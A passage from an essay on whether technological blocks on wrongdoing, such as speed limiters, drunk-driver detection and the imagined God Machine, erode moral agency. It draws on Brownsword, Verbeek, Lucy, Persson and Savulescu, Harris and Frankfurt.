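Lawmakers have been more cautious with speed. BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* reports that all new cars in the EU have had to include speed assistance since 2024. The system reads road signs or uses a digital map, and drivers can override it or switch it off until they next start the car. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, expects the rule to cut road deaths by 20%, but the actual reduction will depend on how many drivers leave the system on.

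American states are applying stricter devices to far fewer people. These devices prevent a car from exceeding the posted limit, or a speed slightly above it, without applying the brakes. *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks*, in the lorry drivers' magazine Land Line, describes eight laws in force or forthcoming, and 92Q's *Habitual Speeders In Maryland Could Face GPS Based Vehicle Restrictions* gives the dates for Maryland's pilot.

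| Place | Start | Who has to install a limiter | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | July 2026 | Drivers whom a judge orders to, after severe speeding, reckless driving or racing | Usually six months |
| Maryland | By October 2027 | Repeat offenders who want their licence back | Pilot ends in June 2031 |
| New York City | 2027 | Drivers with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year | 45 days to comply or lose the registration |
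| Arizona | July 2027 | Some serious speeders, instead of losing their licence | Allows up to 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds |
| Hawaii | January 2028 | Drivers whom a court orders to, after excessive speeding | Set by the court |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Drivers who lose their licence after two serious offences in 12 months | Six months to a year |
| Georgia | July 2028 | Drivers whom a judge orders to, after extreme speeding or reckless driving | Set by the court |
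| Washington State | January 2029 | Drivers convicted of reckless or excessive speeding | Up to 150 days, with three overrides a month |

Most of these laws require a conviction first, so Rich would class them as ordinary crime control. New York's pilot comes closer to his impossibility structure, because a camera photographs the number plate and can't show a court who was driving. The city's drivers also illustrate Shavell's first condition. A driver who gets 16 camera tickets in a year, at $50 each, has paid $800 and kept speeding. A higher fine would punish a poor driver who speeds once or twice much more than a rich one who speeds every week.

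The laws also replace licence suspension, which is a weak threat because many suspended drivers keep driving. A limiter lets them drive to work but prevents the speeding that made them dangerous. However, it stays with the car, so a driver can avoid it by borrowing another one.

### A sensor in every new car

In 2021 Congress ordered regulators to require technology in new cars that would passively detect a drunk or impaired driver and stop the car from moving, or limit how it moves. The final rule was due in November 2024, but regulators hadn't proposed one by late October 2026, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an article hostile to the mandate. A Virginia Tech researcher called the original plan to have the technology in cars by 2027 "optimistic at best", according to a report by the local television station WSLS, *Federal law could require impaired driver detection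 technology in new vehicles* (2026).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency responsible, explained the delay to Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit, and camera systems that look for drowsiness can't reliably recognise drunkenness. The agency also has to write a test that lets manufacturers know in advance whether their cars will pass, so engineers are building devices that imitate a drunk person's breath. If the system detects an impaired driver while the car is moving, stopping the car in its lane could cause a crash.

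NHTSA's main worry about devices that stop drunk drivers is error. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and the agency warns that even a device with 99.9% accuracy could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes. An error on one trip in a thousand would mean even more, about 227 million. Drunk drivers make about 127 million trips a year, or one in 1,800, so at that rate nearly two-thirds of the drivers stopped would be sober.

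These numbers have to be weighed against the harm from drunk driving. NHTSA puts the cost to society of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion a year. If the device prevented all of those deaths, it would be worth having as long as the average mistake cost less than about $730, before counting the price of the device or the injuries it prevented. Most people would pay less than that to avoid waiting for a second reading or calling a taxi. With an error on one trip in twenty, the figure would fall to about $15, and the mandate would be much harder to justify. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy, so the objection applies to existing devices, and a sufficiently accurate one could overcome it.

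Even an accurate sensor may face political opposition. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off the mandate's funding. Thomas Massie, the Republican who proposed the cut, gave the example of a mother whose car wrongly identifies her as drunk after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Others call the device a "kill switch" for the government, though the law doesn't give the government remote control of cars. In June a House committee approved an amendment to delay the mandate, order more studies and strengthen privacy protections, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. The seat-belt interlock failed politically although it worked mechanically, and a sensor that stops sober people from driving would be harder to defend.

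### Giving less to someone who controls you

A block that leaves people some choice may also change how they use it. In an experiment published in 2006 by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player, the agent, received 120 points and could give some to another player, the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice open or make it impossible to give less than a fixed minimum. A selfish agent would give nothing if free and the minimum if restricted, so the principal should always get more by restricting him.

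Requiring agents to give a minimum amount often didn't raise the average gift. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave about 17.5 on average, compared with about 23 when they were free to choose any amount. Many agents said they took the restriction as a sign of distrust. It stopped the meanest agents from giving nothing, but more generous agents reduced their gifts by more in total.

Later experiments have given a more mixed picture. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with small and medium minimums four times, with 476 people, and got results that largely conflicted with the original. Some agents gave less when restricted, but usually not enough to make the restriction a mistake. Another experiment, which divided players into groups, again found that control could reduce what people gave. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) reviewed studies from several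 countries and suggest that institutions may affect how people react to control, although systematic evidence is missing.

The experiment is most relevant to rules that set a minimum and rely on people to exceed it. An employer who locks down computers to stop staff from wasting time may get less effort from the conscientious ones. This is less of a concern with a lock that prevents murder, because nobody relies on people to do more than refrain from killing. The experiment also differs from most laws because the agent knew that one particular person had chosen to restrict him. Drivers are less likely to take a limiter personally when every car has the same one, although the protests of 1974 show that some do.

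Threats can do similar harm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, the number stayed high. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare, which Hart said a punishment should not be. Once they saw lateness as something they could buy, they didn't go back to feeling guilty about it.

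## Whether people remain moral agents when they cannot do wrong

The parents at the Israeli day-care centres seem to have shifted from asking whether lateness was unfair to the staff to asking whether it was worth the fine. A barrier could go further and lead people to consider only what a machine will let them do. This might weaken their *moral agency*, the capacity to recognise reasons of right and wrong and to act on them.

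### Right, prudent and possible

Brownsword (2009), in *Regulating brain imaging*, describes three "registers" in which regulators can signal that an act is right or wrong, that it is prudent or imprudent, or that it is impossible. A roadside sign about children at play appeals to a driver's conscience, and a sign about speed cameras appeals to his wish to avoid a fine. A speed limiter appeals to neither, because it prevents him from going any faster.

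Rich groups conscience and fear together when he contrasts "shouldn't" with "can't". Brownsword separates them because someone who obeys out of fear is already thinking differently from someone who obeys out of conviction. Moral and prudential signals both rest on the assumption that people could have acted otherwise, which is why we hold people responsible for what they do. That assumption is false once a block leaves people no option but to comply.

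Regulators often shift from one way of securing compliance to another without deciding to. In December 2018, drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for two days. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) reports that some people wanted stricter rules, and the government promised new police powers and a wider no-fly zone. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. Brownsword places technological tools on a spectrum. At the soft end, cameras and DNA tests make rule-breakers easier to catch, which gives people a stronger prudential reason to obey. At the hard end, the tools make it impossible to disobey.

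SCL's *Regulating Technologies*, a report of one of his lectures, describes his fear that as the moral side of people's decisions shrinks, they no longer do the right things for the right reason, and "we risk demeaning ourselves".

### The argument in steps

The argument against widespread blocking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A moral community needs members who do the right thing because it is right.
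2. People can do this only if there are occasions on which they could do otherwise.
3. Widespread blocking removes those occasions.
4. Widespread blocking therefore erodes the moral community.

A moral community, in this sense, is a group of people who try to work out what they owe one another and to act on it. Its members can hold opposite views on abortion or eating meat, as long as each is trying to do what is right.

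Because the argument emphasises motive, it also counts against very effective punishment. If detection were almost certain, most people would behave well out of prudence. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Plato's characters discuss whether anyone would stay honest with such a ring. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, observes that moral reasons matter most where nobody risks getting caught. The argument therefore favours punishment over blocking only when punishment often fails, which is hard to recommend as a policy for the police.

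The argument's conclusion follows only if blocking would leave people too few occasions on which they could do wrong. People may need some such occasions, but they don't need every possible one, and blocking might leave plenty. Some philosophers also doubt that people need such occasions at all. They cite Harry Frankfurt's examples of someone who acts for his own reasons and never meets the barrier that would have stopped him from doing otherwise.

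If brain science showed that nobody ever really chooses, the dispute might seem pointless. Brownsword says he doesn't know whether it will show this, but he points out that the discovery would embarrass both sides, since the people who design the barriers also believe they are choosing.

### The chaplain and the doctor

Brownsword introduces the argument through Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes a prison treatment called Ludovico's Technique, which conditions him to feel sick at the thought of violence. The prison chaplain complains that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice". Dr Brodsky, who runs the treatment, replies that he and his colleagues are "concerned only with cutting down crime".

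The chaplain suggests that choosing to do wrong is better than being unable to choose. Brownsword broadly agrees with him but rejects this claim, because it ranks the chance to lead a moral life above the interest in having any life at all. He makes the milder claim that doing right by choice, and for the right reason, is better than doing it because of conditioning.

Hardly anyone would disagree with the milder claim, but it compares two worlds in which people behave well. A government considering a block has to compare a world in which nobody commits a certain crime with one in which most people refrain by choice and a few commit it, and the milder claim does not settle which of those is better.

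The novel is also an imperfect guide to blocking, because Ludovico's Technique changes Alex, whereas a speed limiter changes only his car. With the limiter, he would still want to speed, and he could still come to think that speeding was wrong. Blocking harms his moral capacity only if he needs occasions to use it. The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr argued in a 2010 essay on digital locks that people do need such occasions. He followed Aristotle in holding that people become honest by practising honesty, much as a musician learns by playing. On this view, someone who grows up with software that permits only lawful copying never gets to practise.

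### Two coasts

Brownsword tests his own view by comparing two imaginary societies, the East coast and the West coast. The names recall Lessig's terms for the laws made in Washington and the software written in California. The East coast has rules, penalties and persuasion, as real countries do. On the West coast, technology controls everyone's conduct so completely that nobody can do wrong.

He makes the West coast as attractive as he can. Its regulators always mean well, and in an earlier article he even let them enforce whatever moral code the person choosing between the coasts preferred. He still could not bring himself to choose the West coast. He suspects he may not have believed his assumption that the regulators would always behave like saints, but he says the reluctance remains when he tries his best to believe it.

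Brownsword finds that citizens on the West coast, unlike those on the East coast, neither help to decide the rules nor choose whether to follow them. Blocking takes away only the choice of whether to follow the rules, since a parliament can debate a law on speed limiters as openly as a law on fines. The West coast has no such debate because Brownsword gives it a ruling elite.

In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, an article about machines that learn, Brownsword (2017) considers a self-driving car that has to "choose" whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. He argues that humans have not abandoned their moral responsibility just because none of them is deciding at that moment. If the community debated how to program the car, it made its moral decision then. On this view, citizens who vote to make a harmful act impossible are also exercising moral agency, though each has only one vote among millions.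 Their grandchildren will inherit barriers they were never asked about, but an expiry date on the law would give them a say.

Brownsword admits that the East coast has difficulty explaining why the moral life is worth protecting. If people value morality because it keeps them safe, they should switch to technology as soon as it keeps them safer. If they value morality for its own sake, a critic can say that they are merely attached to a familiar way of life. In response, Brownsword draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for purposes of his own would be irrational to deny that he owes respect to others who do the same. On this view, a person who does right because he recognises that duty acts as a rational being should, whether or not it makes him safer. Brownsword calls the argument complex and contested, and he ends the article without deciding between the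 coasts.

### One lock or thousands

Blocking a single option hardly affects anybody's moral life. A driver whose car has a speed limiter can still lie to his employer, ignore a pedestrian who needs help or refuse to let another car into the queue. Brownsword concedes there is no reason to think that locks on doors and safes fatally damaged moral communities in earlier centuries.

Grocers once kept most goods behind a counter and fetched what each customer asked for. Self-service spread in the twentieth century and made shoplifting much easier. Few people would say that the old counters weakened customers' honesty, or that supermarkets improve people's characters by making theft easier.

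Brownsword replies that modern tools can do more than a door lock. They can disable the would-be wrongdoer instead of only protecting his target, and automation can remove people from an activity altogether. He is also discussing a concerted effort by the state, not householders each fitting a lock. He compares the change to turning up the heating, where warm and hot differ only in degree but we aren't comfortable at every temperature.

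Whether the state requires the preventive measure seems less important than the other points. If every door is locked, a thief has the same options whether the householders chose the locks or a statute required them. A statute makes it easier to know whom to complain to and harder for any one household to opt out, but it doesn't change how much practice the thief gets at being honest.

In 2011 Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who studies regulation by design, compared the accumulation of such restrictions to the "tragedy of the commons". Herders who share a pasture each gain the full value of an extra cow but bear only part of the damage it does to the grass, so together they ruin the pasture. Similarly, a transport ministry that requires speed limiters can count the lives it saves, but has no reason to count its own small contribution to a society in which people rarely have to decide anything.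 Each restriction could then look worthwhile by itself even if all of them together did serious harm.

The comparison explains why people might not notice the harm building up, but it doesn't show that the harm occurs. Herders can see how much grass is left, but nobody can measure how much moral capacity a society has left. The available evidence is indirect. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment shows how people react to distrust in a single game, not what happens to their characters. Convicted drivers who had once had alcohol locks did no worse afterwards than those who hadn't, so the locks don't seem to have weakened their self-restraint. But those drivers were adults who had the locks for months, while Kerr's argument is mainly about people who have lived with such controls all their lives, and there is no comparable evidence about them.

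A pasture also has a limited amount of grass, whereas new activities keep creating new ways to behave badly. For example, the temptation to read a partner's text messages did not exist in 1970.

The kind of conduct that blocks cover probably matters more than the number of blocks. Much of everyday morality consists of keeping promises, telling the truth, sharing credit and looking after people who are ill or difficult. Even the Sysop, which blocks far more than any real government could, would refuse only acts that violated somebody's rights. Its citizens could presumably still neglect their friends, break hearts and be rude to strangers. A would-be murderer could no longer be proud of holding back, however, and people might have plenty of practice at kindness but almost none at courage, because nobody could seriously threaten anybody.

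### Where the freed attention goes

A defender of blocking could say, with some truth, that people who no longer have to resist one temptation will have more attention for better things. A nurse who can't open a celebrity's file spends no effort resisting the urge to look, and can think about the patient in front of her. But most nurses never feel the urge, so they gain very little.

People may also make fewer decisions. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher, imagines a hotel sales representative called Diana, whose digital assistant organises her life through her phone, house, car and office. Brownsword asks what would happen if Diana also relied on it to analyse her moral dilemmas and tell her what to do. He has no objection to her using it as a "critical friend" that questions her reasoning, but he objects if she habitually follows its advice or hands her decisions over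 to it, and he warns that the habit may be hard to reverse.

Diana could overrule her assistant at any time, but she has got out of the habit. Her case suggests that moral agency can decline even when every option remains open, including the option of doing wrong. She might be better off with an assistant that refused to advise her on certain questions, which would itself be a kind of block.

Hildebrandt has proposed "legal protection by design" as a remedy for devices that enforce rules. She argues that designers should make sure people can still disobey a legal rule and contest it in court. An override lets them disobey and an appeal lets them contest the rule, though both have drawbacks.

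Brownsword considers two overrides for a self-driving car. The first would let passengers stop to help an injured stranger or rush somebody to hospital, so that the car didn't take away their chance to do right. The second would let them cancel a setting that minimises deaths in a crash, so that they kept the choice to do wrong. He calls the second a "hostage to fortune" but says that a community anxious to preserve such choices might take it seriously. The first is much easier to defend, because without it the injured person also loses the passengers' help. The second would preserve the passengers' moral freedom at the risk of other people's lives.

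### The victims

Brownsword examines two compromises between punishing crimes and making them impossible. Under one, the state may use technology to catch offenders but never to prevent an offence. Alex remains free to commit any crime, but he is always caught and tried. Apart from the worry that certain detection would leave people no room to act for moral reasons, Brownsword sees two objections. The scheme keeps giving a choice to people who have repeatedly abused it. It also treats murder like petty mischief, as something Alex may do if he accepts the punishment, though no punishment brings back the dead. Brownsword imagines that Alex is finally reformed, only to become another young thug's first victim.

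Under the other compromise, the state blocks only the gravest crimes. It must not watch people too intrusively for lesser ones, and it may treat offenders only if they consent. Alex can still commit minor offences but can't seriously hurt anyone. Most people would probably want something close to this, but Brownsword has a serious doubt about the scheme. People need protection from violence before they can pursue any plans, so the reason for respecting others is clearest in the case of violence, which is where the scheme takes away the choice. He also points out that anyone can be wrong about morality, so a block may stop someone from doing what he sincerely believes is his duty.

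That last point is strong for a doctor who believes she should help a dying patient end his life, but weak for Alex, who doesn't think he has a duty to beat up strangers.

Brownsword considers the reverse scheme, which would block petty nuisances but leave serious crimes possible for the sake of moral education. He doubts that citizens would accept it. It would also be a bad policy, since each failed lesson would do serious harm.

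Brownsword also asks whether it would help to protect the victims instead of restraining Alex. If everybody wore a light, unremovable flak jacket that made attacking them feel like hitting a brick wall, Alex could still choose between right and wrong. Brownsword says the likely objection is that if Alex can't do real harm, his attack is hardly a wrong, and he won't learn to do right unless he can do real wrong.

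If that objection is correct, Alex's moral education needs people he can injure, who have not agreed to take part and have moral lives of their own. If he murders a librarian, she can no longer do anything for the right reason. So even someone who values moral agency above everything else has to weigh her agency against whatever Alex gains from being able to kill her, much as the argument about freedom had to count the neighbour's lost choices.

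By 2017 Brownsword was giving this more weight. He holds that regulators must protect three sets of conditions that everyone needs, whatever their moral views. The first set sustains life itself, and includes food, a habitable planet, and protection from disease and assault. The second lets people plan their own lives, and includes enough trust in others that they aren't always on the defensive. The third lets them develop and use moral judgement.

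A block that protects life may also take away a moral choice. Brownsword distinguishes two positions on such blocks. "Unrestricted moralists" want people to do right for the right reason in everything, even in refraining from murder. "Restricted moralists" want this only for acts that don't directly damage the conditions of life and planning, so they need not object to a block that protects those conditions. Brownsword doesn't choose between them. He asks what could rationally justify still relying on people's free choice where rules have failed and a barrier might work, and whether the restricted view would leave people enough to decide for themselves.

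The restricted view is hard to reject for the worst acts. If a device could reliably prevent the release of a deadly virus, someone who held the unrestricted view would have to argue that everyone should risk death so that a would-be mass murderer could choose not to release it. But the exception is hard to keep small. Food, health and public safety are all conditions of life, and an official could describe a block on sugary drinks as protecting them. Mill warned that officials can justify almost any preventive measure this way. The exception stays narrow only if it is limited to acts that directly destroy what other people need to live, and Brownsword's definition suggests this limit.

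### Technology has always shaped choices

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that technology has always helped to shape what people see as a moral question and how they answer it. He therefore rejects the assumption, which seems to underlie the whole argument, that people make free moral choices until technology interferes. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan. It shows parents the fetus, and if it reveals a serious condition, they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Refusing the scan is also a decision, and their grandparents never had to make it.

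For Verbeek, freedom lies in how people relate to technological influence, not in escaping it. People can understand that influence, adapt to it and help to shape it. He argues that because designers can't avoid affecting how people behave, they should do it deliberately, and citizens should take part.

Verbeek is right that a world without such devices is not a natural one. A wide, straight road encourages speeding, and somebody decided to build a car that can reach 120 miles an hour, so a speed limiter replaces one designer's choice with another's. But it doesn't follow that all influences on choice are equal. A prenatal scan gives parents a decision to make, while a speed limiter takes one away from the driver. It still makes sense to ask which of these a given device does.

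His account of freedom as a relation to technology is more useful. The Americans who objected to the seat-belt interlock in 1974 had such a relation to it, and they could fight it because they noticed when it kept their cars from starting. People can't relate in this way to a filter they have never noticed. Blocking probably does least harm to moral agency when people can see the barrier, know whose rule it enforces and argue about whether it should be there.

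### Private law without people

Lucy offers the most detailed test of whether technology reduces human agency, which he defines more broadly than moral agency. On what he calls the thin view, an agent is aware of the world, deliberates about it and has some control over how it acts in it. Choosing a plumber counts as exercising agency, and so does many animals' search for food. He intentionally leaves out autonomy, the ability to step back from one's desires and decide which of them to act on, so someone who follows every impulse can still be an agent.

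He asks us to imagine replacing large parts of private law, the law that governs people's dealings with one another, with technology. Programs on shared ledgers like Ethereum's would automatically carry out contracts, property sales and trusts. Geofences would instantly enforce the boundaries of land, possessions and personal space. Infallible self-driving vehicles, along with AI nurses, surgeons, accountants and building inspectors, would end negligence lawsuits. An error-proof digital register would record who owned what.

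Lucy's intuitive answer is that this world would contain less human agency than ours, all else being equal. People would no longer decide whether to perform a contract. Because they could not drive carelessly, they could not take care either. They would also stop discussing what counts as doing a job properly. A patient could ask a robot surgeon about the options, but the surgeon would be unlikely to raise them unless programmed to. Nobody could contest the register or the geofence unless the designers had provided a way to do so.

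Such decisions can be as small and common as whether to pay the rent on time. If a tenant loses his job, an ordinary lease lets him buy food first and pay late, and his landlady can decide not to press him. A self-executing lease takes the money on the first of the month. The landlady can still send it back if she thinks to, but the tenant no longer has a decision to make.

One objection is that agency would only move elsewhere, since people freed from contracts and paperwork could spend their time on things they cared about more. Lucy quotes Marx and Engels on a society in which a person could hunt in the morning, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner. He accepts that his intuitive answer would be wrong if this outcome were certain, because the world would contain as much agency as before, and of a better kind. He thinks it unlikely because the companies behind most of this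 technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy.

That is a prediction about companies, and it doesn't show that agency can't move. A public body might run the same systems with more respect for the people who used them. The objection has a different weakness if one cares about moral agency in particular. Hunting and fishing involve many choices, but they rarely test anyone's honesty the way an unpaid debt does. If people had more hobbies and fewer debts, they could have more agency in Lucy's sense while doing less of what Kerr wants them to practise.

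Another objection is that agency would pass to the machines. Hildebrandt uses the term "data-driven agency" for systems that observe the world through digital data and act on what they compute. Examples range from a program that turns on the heating when the temperature drops to one that decides who gets social security benefits. If such systems performed our contracts, people might lose agency to them without the total amount of agency in the world falling.

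Lucy says that on the thin view, machines' agency looks very similar to ours, and the two differ roughly as one bicycle differs from another. But he argues that human agents matter more. We value tools for what they do for us, whereas human beings, and quite possibly many animals, also have value in themselves. Some philosophers base this value on the capacity to set one's own goals. A person needs agency to pursue the goals she has set, so moving it from people to tools is a loss even if the total amount of agency stays the same.

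Some readers will think he concedes too much, since a heating controller doesn't seem to deliberate. His reply works whether or not it does, but depends on the machines being tools. If the systems that ran our contracts were digital minds with interests, as Bostrom and Shulman think possible, the agency they gained would also matter for their sake. Lucy would then need some other reason to regret the change.

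Lucy also answers the objection that agency cannot be counted, by adapting Carter's and Steiner's way of counting freedom. But he assumes that everything else stays the same, and a full count would include the lives that automation saves. Infallible vehicles would prevent more than a million road deaths worldwide every year. While drivers would lose the chance to be careful, the people saved would keep all their remaining choices, so for traffic, human agency might well increase. Lucy's answer is more convincing for contracts and property, where the harm that automation prevents is often no worse than a late payment, and where people lose many small decisions about when to insist on their rights.

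He ends by doubting his own concern, because the agency people lose often seems to consist of chances to break the law, and it is not obvious why anyone should miss those. Lucy says we can regret the loss only if agency has value whatever people do with it, and perhaps only if there is a right to do wrong. Jeremy Waldron defended such a right in 1981. In his example, a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperate charity may be acting badly, but other people ought not to stop him. Waldron's right protects selfish and foolish choices about one's own affairs. The landlady could therefore use it to object to a lease that forgave her tenant's rent without asking her, but Alex could not use it to object to the flak jackets.

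## Blocking the intention, the act or the harm

The measures Brownsword discusses for controlling Alex take effect at different points. Ludovico's Technique keeps him from attacking, while the flak jackets only keep an attack from hurting anyone. The drunk-proof car comes in between, because a driver can decide to drive drunk and press the starter, but the engine won't run.

A block can thus keep a person from forming a harmful intention, from acting on it, or from succeeding in the harm.

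| Where the block falls | Example | What the person can still do | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A drug that removes the urge to attack people | Whatever he still wants to do | Access to his body or mind |
| Act | A car that won't start for a drunk driver | Decide to drive drunk, and try to | A way to recognise the forbidden act in time |
| Harm | A flak jacket that nobody can remove | Decide on an attack and carry it out | Control over what happens to the victim |

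The Sysop intervenes somewhere between the act and the harm. It blocks an act when it refuses to let a man turn metal into a laser, but it comes closer to blocking the harm when it lets people handle dangerous technologies and stops only their use against others. Neither approach stops a man from hating his neighbour, planning to burn her house down and giving the order.

Blocking harm earlier requires more knowledge of people but less control over the world. Acts are hard to judge because their effects can take time. *Machine Ethics* gives the example of a killer robot that arranges for its target to die a week later. A system that checked acts would have to predict that death, but one that protected the victim could wait, provided it could still reach her a week later.

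### A machine that changes people's minds

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that scientific progress lets ever fewer people do ever more damage, for instance with a genetically engineered smallpox virus. They have argued that humanity may need drugs or other biomedical treatments to strengthen people's sympathy and sense of justice. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson 2012), they imagine going further, with a computer that blocks intentions directly. According to Pastwa, in *The God Machine*, genetically modified neurons in this story give off light signals, an optical network that has replaced mobile phones picks them up, and self-improving computers interpret them.

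The God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, rape or torture, and it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. Petty theft and tax evasion remain possible. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) treat interference with freedom as bad in itself, so they think only preventing something worse can justify it.

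They claim that most people would lose very little. If someone never comes close to murder, the machine never intervenes, and he makes all his decisions for the reasons he would have had anyway. In the 2012 paper they doubt that even a would-be murderer loses much. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they write that "we are not free to commit serious crime even now", because the law prohibits it on pain of punishment.

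That treats being forbidden to do something as the same as being unable to do it, whereas Steiner and Carter distinguish the two. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu accepted that the machine removes the ability as well as the permission, but argued that the horror of the acts justifies removing the ability.

The abstract of *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the machine makes sense, given how beliefs and desires normally lead to intentions. Suppose it deletes a man's decision to kill his brother but leaves his wish for revenge and his belief that his brother ruined him. He would probably make the same decision again within minutes. The machine would have to keep deleting it, or alter the wish and the belief, neither of which is a crime. It might therefore interfere with far more of his mind than the single decision its inventors meant it to delete.

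### The freedom to fall

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris takes his objection to such proposals from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. If something closes that gap, good conduct is no longer a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

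Harris approves of using education, public disapproval and legislation to improve how people behave, because they give people reasons not to do wrong while leaving them able to do it. He thinks these methods have greatly reduced racism. He also doubts that better motives would avert the worst dangers, and cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that an incompetent person could cause a disaster as well as a malicious one. A drug that made every laboratory technician kinder would not stop one of them from leaving a valve open. Blocks on the act or the harm can also stop careless people, as the drunk-proof car does when a driver wrongly believes that he is sober. Persson and Savulescu suggest that the God Machine might also prevent unintended killings, but to do so it would have to watch for more than murderous decisions.

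In a later book Harris called the machine "horrific" and compared living under it to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think he exaggerates. They reply that laws restrict people too, and nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. Harris had also complained that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from theft and tax evasion, and that whatever someone might learn from torturing a child isn't worth the torture.

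Harris asked who would review the machine's decisions. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could decide the borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, would always be forbidden. If members were about to permit them, the machine would interfere with the members' decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

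Constitutions also put some rules beyond the reach of a majority, but legislators can still propose a change and argue for it, even if they lose. The God Machine would stop them before they could propose one. If its builders had put the wrong act on the permanent list, the people best placed to correct the mistake would change their minds without knowing why.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, adds that a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself and might draw its own conclusions. It might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation and arrange for all future children to lack both, and the children would never know what they had missed. The example is far-fetched, but smaller errors would be just as hard to detect. A sober driver whose car won't start knows that something has gone wrong and can complain, but a man who has forgotten what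 he was about to do can't complain because neither he nor his family knows that anything has happened.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's idea of domination and concludes that everyone under the God Machine would be unfree, including people it never touches. The same objection applies to the Sysop, but whoever controls a machine that can rewrite minds can also remove people's wish to object, which no operator of barriers can do.

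Sparrow also contrasts the machine with moral education. A teacher has to be ready to give reasons the pupil could accept, and the pupil may disagree and even change the teacher's mind. Biomedical control treats the person as an object to adjust. Locking a door doesn't involve giving reasons either, but people can still argue about whether it should be locked.

### Frankfurt's cases

Persson and Savulescu's main reply to Harris relies on an argument that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Diéguez and Véliz's *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* retells it. A man called Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Jones to shoot Smith, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, and shoots Smith for his own reasons.

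Because of Black's plan, Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith. Yet Jones seems as guilty as any other murderer, since Black never intervened. If so, the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise, is false. Persson and Savulescu imagine the reverse case, in which a device in someone's brain would force him to make the right decision if he were about to make the wrong one. He makes the right decision unaided, so the device stays idle, and they see no reason to praise him less than someone without the device.

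Frankfurt's critics, among them the philosopher David Widerker, have asked how Black can know when to step in. Black needs a sign, before Jones decides, of what Jones will decide. If the sign is infallible, something has already settled the decision, and people who think responsibility requires an open future will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign can be wrong, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

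The God Machine runs into the same difficulty. If it acts before a man decides to kill, it has to rely on a prediction. If it acts just afterwards, it only stops him from carrying out the decision or remembering it. He would keep what John Martin Fischer calls a "flicker of freedom", since he could still choose to kill, though the choice would last only an instant.

Even if Frankfurt is right, his argument covers only people whom the God Machine leaves alone. If Black had stepped in, Jones would not have been to blame for the shooting. Similarly, a man whose mind the machine changes on his way to a murder deserves no credit for going home.

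*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* also argues that nobody could tell the people the machine had stopped from those who changed their own minds, so it would be hard to know whom to praise. Suppose that 1,000 people come close to deciding on a murder, and that 900 think better of it while the machine stops the other 100. Anyone in the group who later looked back would have to allow a one-in-ten chance that the machine had stopped him. A person who had never felt tempted would have almost no reason to doubt himself, so the uncertainty would fall mainly on those who had struggled hardest and would otherwise deserve the most credit.

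The argument is also about responsibility, which a person can keep while losing freedom. John Locke imagined a man happily talking to a friend in a room, unaware that somebody has locked it. Persson and Savulescu say he stays freely, because the lock plays no part in his decision. Harris says he isn't free to leave. Both can be right if, as Garnett argues, what a person does freely is a separate question from what he is free to do.

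Harris thinks the loss matters even to someone who never finds out about it. Suppose you never travel but feel safer for having a passport, and somebody secretly cancels it. Or suppose a very ill man hoards painkillers so that he can choose when to die, somebody swaps them for sugar pills, and he dies naturally without ever trying to take them. Harris believes both people have been harmed. These examples show that an option can be valuable to someone who never uses it. They are weaker evidence that the option to commit murder is valuable, since few people feel safer for having it, and most feel safer if others don't.

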